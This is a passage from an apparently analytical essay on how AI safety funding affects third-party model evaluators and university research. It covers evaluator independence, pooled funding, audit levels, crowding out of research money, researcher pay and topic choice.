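Other ties are personal. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that these ties would probably disqualify METR under the rules for financial auditors. He also thinks METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

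Bak-Coleman compares this arrangement to investors in BP and Shell funding a charity that sets up the companies' environmental inspectors. Few people would call those inspectors independent. The comparison helps explain the problem of public trust, which is Bak-Coleman's main concern. It is less useful for predicting bias, because donors fund AI safety mostly because they fear what the companies are building. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, and a critic who finds that movement alarmist would expect its evaluators to exaggerate danger.

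The map shows who is connected to whom, but it doesn't show that any evaluator has changed a result. METR told readers that Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence, which counts slightly in METR's favor. A better test would be to give evaluators with different funders the same model and compare their findings, as the technicians in Gujarat did with chimneys.

If the critics persuade people, they could also affect competition. In the earlier example, a clean report from a fully trusted evaluator left a 5% chance of a problem. If readers come to think that a donor-funded evaluator hides as much as a paid one, a clean report from either leaves a 13% chance. Free and paid assessments then become closer substitutes, and a free evaluator can compete only on skill and price.

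### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations have signed an open letter proposing minimum standards. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) appeared on the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture. It has five conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control. Developers don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never pay them according to their findings.
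- Each developer embeds several organizations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and evidence, apart from temporary redactions for reasons such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- Developers can't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators can be confident of staying funded after publishing them.
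- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar work.

Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business because it uses Claude Code. Most large consultancies would also have trouble meeting it if they use a developer's models widely or help clients install them. The condition would therefore protect nonprofits and specialized companies from competitors with far more staff.

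It would still allow a developer to pay a company a fixed fee for evaluations, as long as the money didn't depend on the findings and would continue after a harsh report. The signatories include the heads of companies that sell evaluations, such as Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, and people from METR, SecureBio and Transluce. Many of them would benefit if developers adopted the conditions, which is a reason to be cautious about the exact wording but not the general principle.

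The letter's conditions address Bak-Coleman's complaint less well. An evaluator whose donor owns shares in a developer is not itself owned by that developer, and the letter's only condition on potential conflicts is that evaluators disclose and reduce them. The letter could have included a limit on funding from people with large investments in the companies being evaluated.

### Paying through a pool

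With pooled funding, developers pay into a common fund and a separate body chooses the evaluators. This would be the easiest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy.

Suppose five developers each hire two different evaluators and pay each evaluator $10 million a year. An evaluator that upsets its only client could lose all its income. Now suppose the developers put the same $100 million into a pool that supports all ten evaluators equally. If one developer leaves the pool over a harsh report, every evaluator loses $2 million, including the one that wrote it. That evaluator therefore has much less reason to hide what it finds.

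A developer still has a reason to leave, and the pool would collapse if several developers left. A voluntary pool would work better if members had to pay several years in advance. A government could also make payment compulsory, perhaps as a condition of selling the most powerful models.

A pool could help paid companies more than nonprofits, because readers suspect companies rather than nonprofits of protecting their clients. But it could let nonprofits undercut the companies. If an assessment costs $3 million and donors cover $2 million of that, a nonprofit could bid $1 million and win every contract awarded on price. Paying a fixed fee, as Duflo and colleagues did, would remove this advantage and leave evaluators to compete on quality.

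METR might not accept developers' money, even through a pool. If it did, its donors would no longer need to pay for the same work. That would count as crowding out, but it would probably be a good result if the donors moved their money to research that developers have no reason to fund.

### Clearinghouses, audit levels and government

Besides holding the money, a clearinghouse would keep a list of qualified evaluators, match them with developers, and set standard terms for access and publication. Evaluators now have to negotiate these terms with each developer, and a small company may not be able to afford the lawyers. Standard terms would lower that fixed cost for both free and paid evaluators.

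The clearinghouse would also control which assessors could enter the market. If it required three years of experience with frontier models, it would approve METR and Apollo and exclude nearly every new company. Random matching would achieve little while only two or three teams can do a particular kind of assessment. Gujarat had enough auditors to assign them at random, but a developer with a question about the internal workings of its models might be assigned Goodfire every time.

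Another approach is to define what different audits include. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest involves time-limited audits of particular systems, and the highest involves continuous checks that should work even if a company tries to deceive the auditor.

Clear audit levels would help paid evaluators whose buyers can't currently tell a careful audit from a superficial one. They could also help divide the market, with several companies competing to provide the lower levels, which need less access and smaller teams, and donors paying to develop methods for the highest level, where nobody yet knows how to do the work reliably. If a nonprofit gave away lower-level audits, it would be more likely to displace a company, and its staff would have less time for the problems that companies can't solve.

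With government funding, developers would not have to pay their assessors. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, has favored federal support for independent auditors through research funding, training, prizes, data and computing power. It also wants the government to be able to run evaluations itself as a backstop.

Funding shared data and computing power makes it cheaper for anyone, including companies, to enter the market. Funding a government team that tests every model for free could leave companies with less to sell, especially since readers may trust a public body more than a company the developer hired. The team would do less damage if it rechecked a random sample of other evaluators' work, as the technicians did in Gujarat. These checks would make honest paid evaluators more credible, which could increase what developers are willing to pay them.

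## University research: money, people and choice of questions

University labs rarely sell assessments to AI developers, so a free evaluator is unlikely to take their customers. But the labs depend on grants and compete with nonprofits and companies for researchers. A donor who pays for a professor's work may also influence what the professor studies.

### Whether public research money replaces private money

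Economists have mostly studied crowding out by asking whether companies spend less on research when the government spends more. David, Hall and Toole's *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (1999) reviewed 33 results from 35 years of such studies. In 11 of the 33, public money on balance replaced private money. Studies of individual firms and laboratories found this much more often (9 out of 19) than studies of whole industries or countries (2 out of 14).

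Part of that gap may be real. A firm that wins a government contract might cut its own research budget while its discoveries lead other firms to spend more. But David and colleagues give two reasons to doubt the industry-level results. A promising area of science attracts public and private money at the same time, so the two can rise together even if neither causes the other. Government spending can also push up researchers' pay, so that companies spend more on research without doing more of it.

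Most of the 33 results concern government contracts with companies, so they are a poor guide to the effects of a foundation's grant to a professor. Toole's study of the American drug industry is more relevant because it covers public research in universities and nonprofit institutes. A 1% increase in the accumulated stock of public basic research led drug companies to spend about 0.5% more on their own research, but only after six to eight years. The delay would probably be shorter in AI, where a company can often try an idea from a paper within weeks.

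Universities don't always have this effect. Adams surveyed 208 industrial laboratories and found that publicly funded academic research led them to spend more on following academic work, but not more on learning from outsiders overall. It seems to have redirected this spending more than increased it.

### Health grants and company patents

The way the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards grants allows a better test. Panels of scientists in fields such as cell signaling rank applications that concern many diseases. Each institute, such as the National Cancer Institute, then funds its own applications in order of those rankings until its money runs out. Whether an application in the top 12% of its panel wins a grant can therefore depend on how the institute's other applicants ranked that year.

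*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) compares research areas that had equally good applications but, by luck, received different amounts of money. In the paper's 2017 revision, an extra $10 million for an area led to 2.3 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies, or about one patent for every two or three grants.

Azoulay and colleagues' estimate is net of crowding out, because they counted all private patents in related areas, including those that didn't build on NIH research. If companies had abandoned as many projects as the grants inspired, the total wouldn't have risen. About half the additional patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was for, so a study of a single disease would have missed them.

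Donors hope for something similar from published AI safety research, which companies can use for purposes the donor never thought of. But a drug company can patent what it develops and sell it to a large market. A company that reads a paper on detecting deceptive models may have no customers for a detector, so the same funding might produce much less commercial activity.

### Why rejected applicants still publish

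Grants seem to matter much less when researchers compare individual scientists. Jacob and Lefgren (2011) examined applications for the NIH's standard research grant from 1980 to 2000, using the funding cutoff to separate the effect of a grant from the quality of the applicant. Winning a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They attribute this small effect to rejected applicants finding money elsewhere.

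A later study of NIH applicants near the cutoff, *Early-career setback and future career impact*, also found that narrow winners and near misses published about the same number of papers over ten years. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the winners. But the study followed only scientists who stayed active in the NIH system. If rejection drove the weaker applicants out, the near misses who remained would look better than all near misses would.

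These results and the patent study could both be right, even though they seem to conflict. Suppose the NIH funds researcher A and narrowly rejects researcher B, who then wins a foundation grant that would otherwise have gone to researcher C. A and B publish equally, so comparing them shows no effect, but that comparison leaves out C, who got no money. The NIH grant still raised the number of funded researchers among the three from one to two.

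The same could happen in AI safety. If a professor is turned down for a grant from Coefficient Giving and does the project with government money, comparing successful and unsuccessful applicants would make it look as if the grant makes no difference. To measure its effect, one would have to find out what the government would have paid for if it hadn't funded the professor's project.

If a donor rejects a professor's proposal, the professor's chance of finding other money depends on how they describe the work. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) examined funding acknowledged in papers at leading AI conferences and found that public and nonprofit bodies are the main supporters of AI research. Companies directly funded 9% of the papers in 2022, up from 0.6% in 1998. A professor who wants to make image classifiers more reliable could apply to many of these public funders.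 A project on whether future models might resist being shut down has fewer possible funders, so a donor who pays for it is less likely to replace someone else's money.

### Defense research

Defense spending gives economists another way around the problem that public and private money both follow promising science. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, American spending on defense research rose by 52% in three years, for reasons unrelated to any industry's commercial prospects. Aerospace companies depend far more on this money than textile companies do, so the increase affected some industries much more than others.

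*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) uses differences in defense research spending across 26 industries in OECD countries over 23 years, along with data on French firms from 1980 to 2015. A 10% increase in government-funded research led to 4.3% more privately funded research. The paper estimates that $3.0 billion of defense research in the American aerospace industry in 2002 led to another $1.6 billion of private research. This is about 54 cents for each public dollar, well short of the £2 per pound that the British government uses as its average for public research.

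Crowding in is probably more likely with defense contracts than with AI safety grants. A defense contract can pay for a laboratory that the company also uses for civilian products, and the government often buys the result. A foundation that funds a paper on AI deception provides neither a laboratory nor a customer. But anyone can read the paper, while secrecy limits what other companies can learn from defense research.

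### When extra money becomes higher pay

The defense study also matters for the dispute over whether research funding produces more research or just better-paid researchers. Goolsbee (1998) points out in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that most research spending goes on salaries. If the number of scientists can't grow quickly, employers with more money have to bid against one another for the same people.

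Goolsbee found, using American wage data, that government research spending significantly raised scientists' pay, especially for defense-related specialists such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. Estimates that ignore this may overstate the effectiveness of research funding by 30–50%, so a program that appears to have bought $14 million of extra research might have bought only $10 million.

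Employers who receive no grants still have to match the higher pay. *Rerouting the pork barrel* quotes Goolsbee's example of computer manufacturers that had to pay their electrical engineers more because the government was hiring people with the same skills. Mining and civil engineers, whose work had little to do with defense, didn't get the same raises.

Suppose 1,000 safety researchers each earn $200,000 a year. Donors spend $40 million to employ 200 of them, and universities, start-ups and AI companies spend $160 million to employ the other 800. Donors then double their spending, and everyone else's budget stays the same.

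| Supply of researchers | Average pay | Donor-funded | Employed by others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | $200,000 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Fixed | $240,000 | 333 | 667 | 1,000 |
| Grows 1% for each 1% rise in pay | $219,000 | 365 | 730 | 1,095 |
| Grows as fast as employers want | $200,000 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |

If the supply of researchers is fixed, donors gain 133 researchers and other employers lose 133, so crowding out of effort is complete. If supply rises a little with pay, donors gain 165 and other employers lose 70, so the losses equal about 42% of the donors' gain. If new researchers enter the field as fast as donors want to hire them, other employers lose no staff.

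A study that counted only money would miss all of this, because the other employers spend $160 million in every row. It could even find crowding in. If the supply of researchers is fixed and the other employers insist on keeping all 800 of their staff, pay has to rise to $400,000. Donors' $80 million then pays for only 200 researchers again, and the other employers spend $320 million. The donors' extra $40 million would seem to have attracted another $160 million from the other employers, even though the same 1,000 people would be doing the same jobs.

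Moretti and colleagues looked for this problem and found that companies hired more research staff, with only limited increases in wages. Their result may differ from Goolsbee's partly because they studied single industries, which can recruit from one another, while a whole country has to train new scientists or attract them from abroad.

The effect of donors' money on pay depends on how many people could do the work. If 100,000 people with machine learning skills could do it, and each earns $200,000, then another $40 million would add only 0.2% to what employers spend on them and hardly change anyone's pay. Far fewer people can lead a team that tests frontier models for deception, so donors who all want to hire the same person will mostly bid up the salary.

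### Where safety researchers work

The supply of safety researchers has grown, so the table's fixed-supply row is too pessimistic for periods longer than a year or two. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 100.

Sorting its list of technical organizations by type gives a rough picture of who employs these people:

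| Employer | Full-time technical staff, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nonprofits, including Apollo Research at the time | 280 |
| Universities | 130 |
| Leading AI companies | 90 |
| Start-ups and other small companies | 70 |
| Government institutes | 50 |

The numbers are guesses, mostly based on organizations' websites. The list includes Apart Research twice, which makes the nonprofit total 10 to 40 people too high. A commenter who does technical safety research at a university says the analysis counts only the staff of organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations. Many academics do the same work without using the label, so the true number at universities is probably much higher.

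Even so, nonprofits seem to be the largest group of employers that specialize in this work. If they recruited mainly from universities, they could seriously damage individual labs. A typical professor's lab has between 3 and 15 people on this list, so losing two senior students could end a line of research.

METR said in a fundraising appeal that it has to compete directly with leading AI companies for staff, and that its fundraising limited its hiring because those companies' pay was rising so fast. METR has raised far more money since then, so it can now make better offers to anyone it wants to hire, including academics.

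Comparable pay figures are hard to find, partly because AI companies and start-ups give staff some of their pay in shares, which nonprofits and universities can't offer. A start-up can compete with a nonprofit by offering the chance of a large payoff from those shares, and a university can offer the freedom to choose one's own questions, but neither advantage does much to attract a candidate who wants a high salary now.

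A nonprofit adds most to public research when it hires people who would otherwise have worked on a company's private projects. If it hires ten researchers and three of them would have published similar work at a university, public research gains seven researchers. If all ten would have done private work at AI companies, it gains ten. High nonprofit pay could therefore help keep people in public research, even though it makes hiring more expensive for universities.

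Researchers often move between these employers. *What holds AI safety together?* mapped co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, which had 1,815 authors. Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, but these people made up over 60% of the top quarter of authors ranked by how much they connected different parts of the network. Most of the people with more than one affiliation had changed jobs in mid-career, often between universities and industry, and only a minority were graduate students leaving for their first job.

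The study doesn't report how many people moved in each direction, so it can't show who is drawing staff from whom. It also found that the large AI companies collaborated relatively little with outsiders, although each of the three largest published more of the papers than any institution outside those three. A university that loses a researcher to one of these companies may therefore lose a collaborator too.

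Training programs know where their graduates go, but a list of current jobs doesn't show what those graduates would have done without the program. MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, says that most of its alumni stay in AI safety. A graduate who joins a nonprofit might otherwise have started a PhD, joined an AI company or left the field. In the last case, the program would have increased the supply of researchers.

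The available evidence suggests that AI companies probably draw more researchers away from universities than nonprofits do. Companies can pay more, and nonprofits also complain of losing people to them. The risk from nonprofits is greatest for work that needs scarce senior people, such as supervising students. If a nonprofit hires one experienced supervisor, a university may train several fewer researchers, which would leave fewer for everyone to hire later.

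### What it takes to change a scientist's topic

Donors can also affect universities by changing what academics work on. This is expensive, at least in medicine. Myers compared the topics on which the NIH requested applications with the earlier work of scientists who could have applied. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes the abstract of an early draft of the study, which estimated that moving a scientist's research topic by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

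Those figures imply a usual budget of about $333,000 a year. A donor with $10 million could pay about 30 such scientists to continue their current work, or get seven or eight of them to switch to a closely related topic. A donor who wants work on a particular topic would do much better to find people already working on something similar.

According to an American Economic Association summary, a topic's similarity to a scientist's earlier work mattered much more than the amount of money in deciding who applied for targeted grants. But *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) also found that the scientists who pursued these grants were more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost.

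Switching topics is probably cheaper in AI. A biologist who switches may need new equipment and years of new samples, while a machine learning researcher can often use the same computers and models. New PhD students have less to give up because they haven't chosen a topic yet. A donor who funds PhD fellowships could redirect a field for much less than the NIH figures suggest, though the change would take several years to notice.

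Because switching research topics is hard, academics also have a reason to relabel what they already do. A professor who studies why image classifiers fail in bad weather can describe this as research on the reliability of advanced AI. If a donor funds 20 projects and 12 of them would have gone ahead under another name, the donor has caused only eight. The grants didn't change what the other 12 studied, which preserves academic independence but gives the donor less additional research than it paid for.

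### Neglected topics or a near-monoculture

Critics worry that donors have too much influence over what counts as AI safety. Campos and Schiff trace many of the field's concepts to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. Terms the two organizations promoted, such as "alignment" and "corrigibility" (roughly, a system's willingness to let people correct it), are still widely used. Only a minority of their members had a background in technical AI research, so some of their ideas may have had little relevance to real systems.

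Campos and Schiff also report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", with shared habits of thought that came partly from the same early community. One dominant funder could make this worse. If Coefficient Giving, which supplies most of the field's philanthropic funding, decided that a line of research was hopeless, a professor who disagreed would have few other specialist donors to ask. Many independent funders would be less likely to all make the same mistake.

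Critics also complain that extreme risks have taken attention from harms that AI already causes. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss, Moure and colleagues, compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers published by leading AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Company research increasingly concentrated on training models and testing them before release. Attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, declined as commercial pressures and concerns about existential risk took precedence.

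That decline was in companies' research, though, and donors don't set companies' research budgets. Stronger evidence against donors would be professors who stopped working on bias because they accepted donors' grants. Most of the critics would probably be less concerned if those professors had given up work on making chatbots slightly faster. Myers's results suggest that few established academics would have left either topic without a lot of money.

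The case for the donors is that hardly anyone else was paying for this work when they started. MIRI began studying the dangers of highly capable AI in 2005, well before most academics took them seriously. Without a few private donors, most of this early research would probably not have happened then, so there was little academic work for it to displace. Safety donors also added their own money and had no control over public budgets, so public funders could continue to support research on bias.

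Both sides may be right about different periods. In 2005, neglect was a good reason to fund almost any serious work on extreme risks. It is a weaker reason now that governments, companies and many universities work on some of the same problems, and a donor today should be able to say which questions others are still ignoring. The risk of a monoculture has probably grown, because the donors' money now reaches many more researchers.

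### Grants for universities

Some programs pay universities directly instead of hiring their researchers away. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) jointly funded a program on the safety of systems that use machine learning. The NSF announced the first awards, totaling $10.9 million, that fall.

A joint program can increase safety research by more than it increases research as a whole. Suppose a donor and a government agency each contribute $5 million, and the agency takes its share from funding for other computer science research. Safety research gains $10 million, but total university research funding rises by only $5 million. The program counts as crowding in if one measures safety research, but not if one measures all research.

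Later programs have also included people outside universities. In 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research from academics and others, expecting to spend about $40 million. The same year, Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropy, announced $10 million for research on the science of AI safety. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project combines money from governments, companies and philanthropies, and offers grants and computing power.

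Computing power may be the most useful form of donor support for academics. Professors can't easily replace it with student labor, and the most important experiments often need large models. A grant of computing time also doesn't directly bid up salaries, so it is less likely than a cash grant to draw researchers away from another group.

University grants also train new researchers, which is an advantage when researchers are scarce. If a PhD student costs $100,000 a year for five years, $40 million pays for 80 students, who also do research while they learn. In the earlier example, where the supply of researchers was fixed, the same $40 million raised salaries without adding any researchers. Spending on students moves the field toward the bottom row of that table, although this takes years and AI companies may hire many of the graduates.

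Donors can easily lose this benefit if they also fund competing employers. A donor who pays for 80 students and also pays nonprofits to hire the students' supervisors may leave the students without supervision. Nonprofits could reduce the damage by letting senior staff keep a part-time university post and continue supervising.

### How much universities already contribute

The amount of academic safety research depends heavily on how it is defined. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* uses a broad definition and lists 11,829 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organization. It puts this at 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. Eight of the ten organizations with the most articles were universities or public research bodies, led by Carnegie Mellon University with 646 and Tsinghua University with 588.

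A field of 600 full-time researchers couldn't have written that many articles, so most must come from people who wouldn't appear in the headcount, such as those who study how to make models more robust or easier to explain.

Safety researchers disagree about how much this wider literature helps with extreme risks. Some think problems such as deceptive models need people who concentrate on them, and that work done for other purposes rarely helps. On this view, even a very good professor may have little to teach a student about controlling a system more capable than people.

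Others reply that universities have far more experienced researchers than the specialized organizations do, and that basic advances often come from people who weren't looking for them. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve milder versions of the same problems. A hospital won't use a diagnostic system that fails on images from a new kind of scanner, so work on unexpected failures doesn't rely on donors who fear catastrophe.

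How much academia contributes relative to donor-funded groups depends heavily on what share of the broad literature one considers useful. Suppose the specialized donor-funded groups averaged 400 technical researchers from 2019 to 2024 and each researcher wrote one useful paper a year, for a total of 2,400. The broad literature would match them if just over 4% of its 56,000 articles were equally useful. Academia would look like a minor contributor if the share were 1%, as would the donor-funded groups if it were 20%.

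Citations don't settle the matter either. Microsoft's articles in the Emerging Technology Observatory data averaged 99.7 citations, slightly more than Carnegie Mellon's 90.3, but a paper on a fashionable subject can collect citations without reducing any serious risk.

Universities also produce the most preprints in AI research in general. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Magnur and Kejriwal, 2026) reports that they still held this lead after the surge in publication that followed ChatGPT's release. Universities and companies collaborate much less than they would if authors paired up at random.

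So donor-funded work hasn't driven universities out of AI safety, but counts of papers can't show whether it helped or harmed them. Suppose a field grows from 100 papers a year to 500, while the number with university authors grows from 80 to 300. The universities' share falls from 80% to 60%, which looks like crowding out, but their output almost quadruples. Neither figure shows what would have happened without the donor-funded groups, and the same is true of the growth of the field as a whole.

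Authors' affiliations can also hide who paid for a paper. A PhD student might write one during a nonprofit fellowship, with a mentor from an AI company, and list only their university. *What holds AI safety together?* acknowledges that such cases may have made universities look more central than they are. The student's paper would count as academic research even if a donor had paid the student, the mentor and the computing bill.

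Tracking individual authors would be more informative than tracking affiliations. Researchers could follow authors from before their first safety grant or fellowship, compare them with applicants who narrowly missed out, and see who changed topic, who left the university and whether anyone replaced them.
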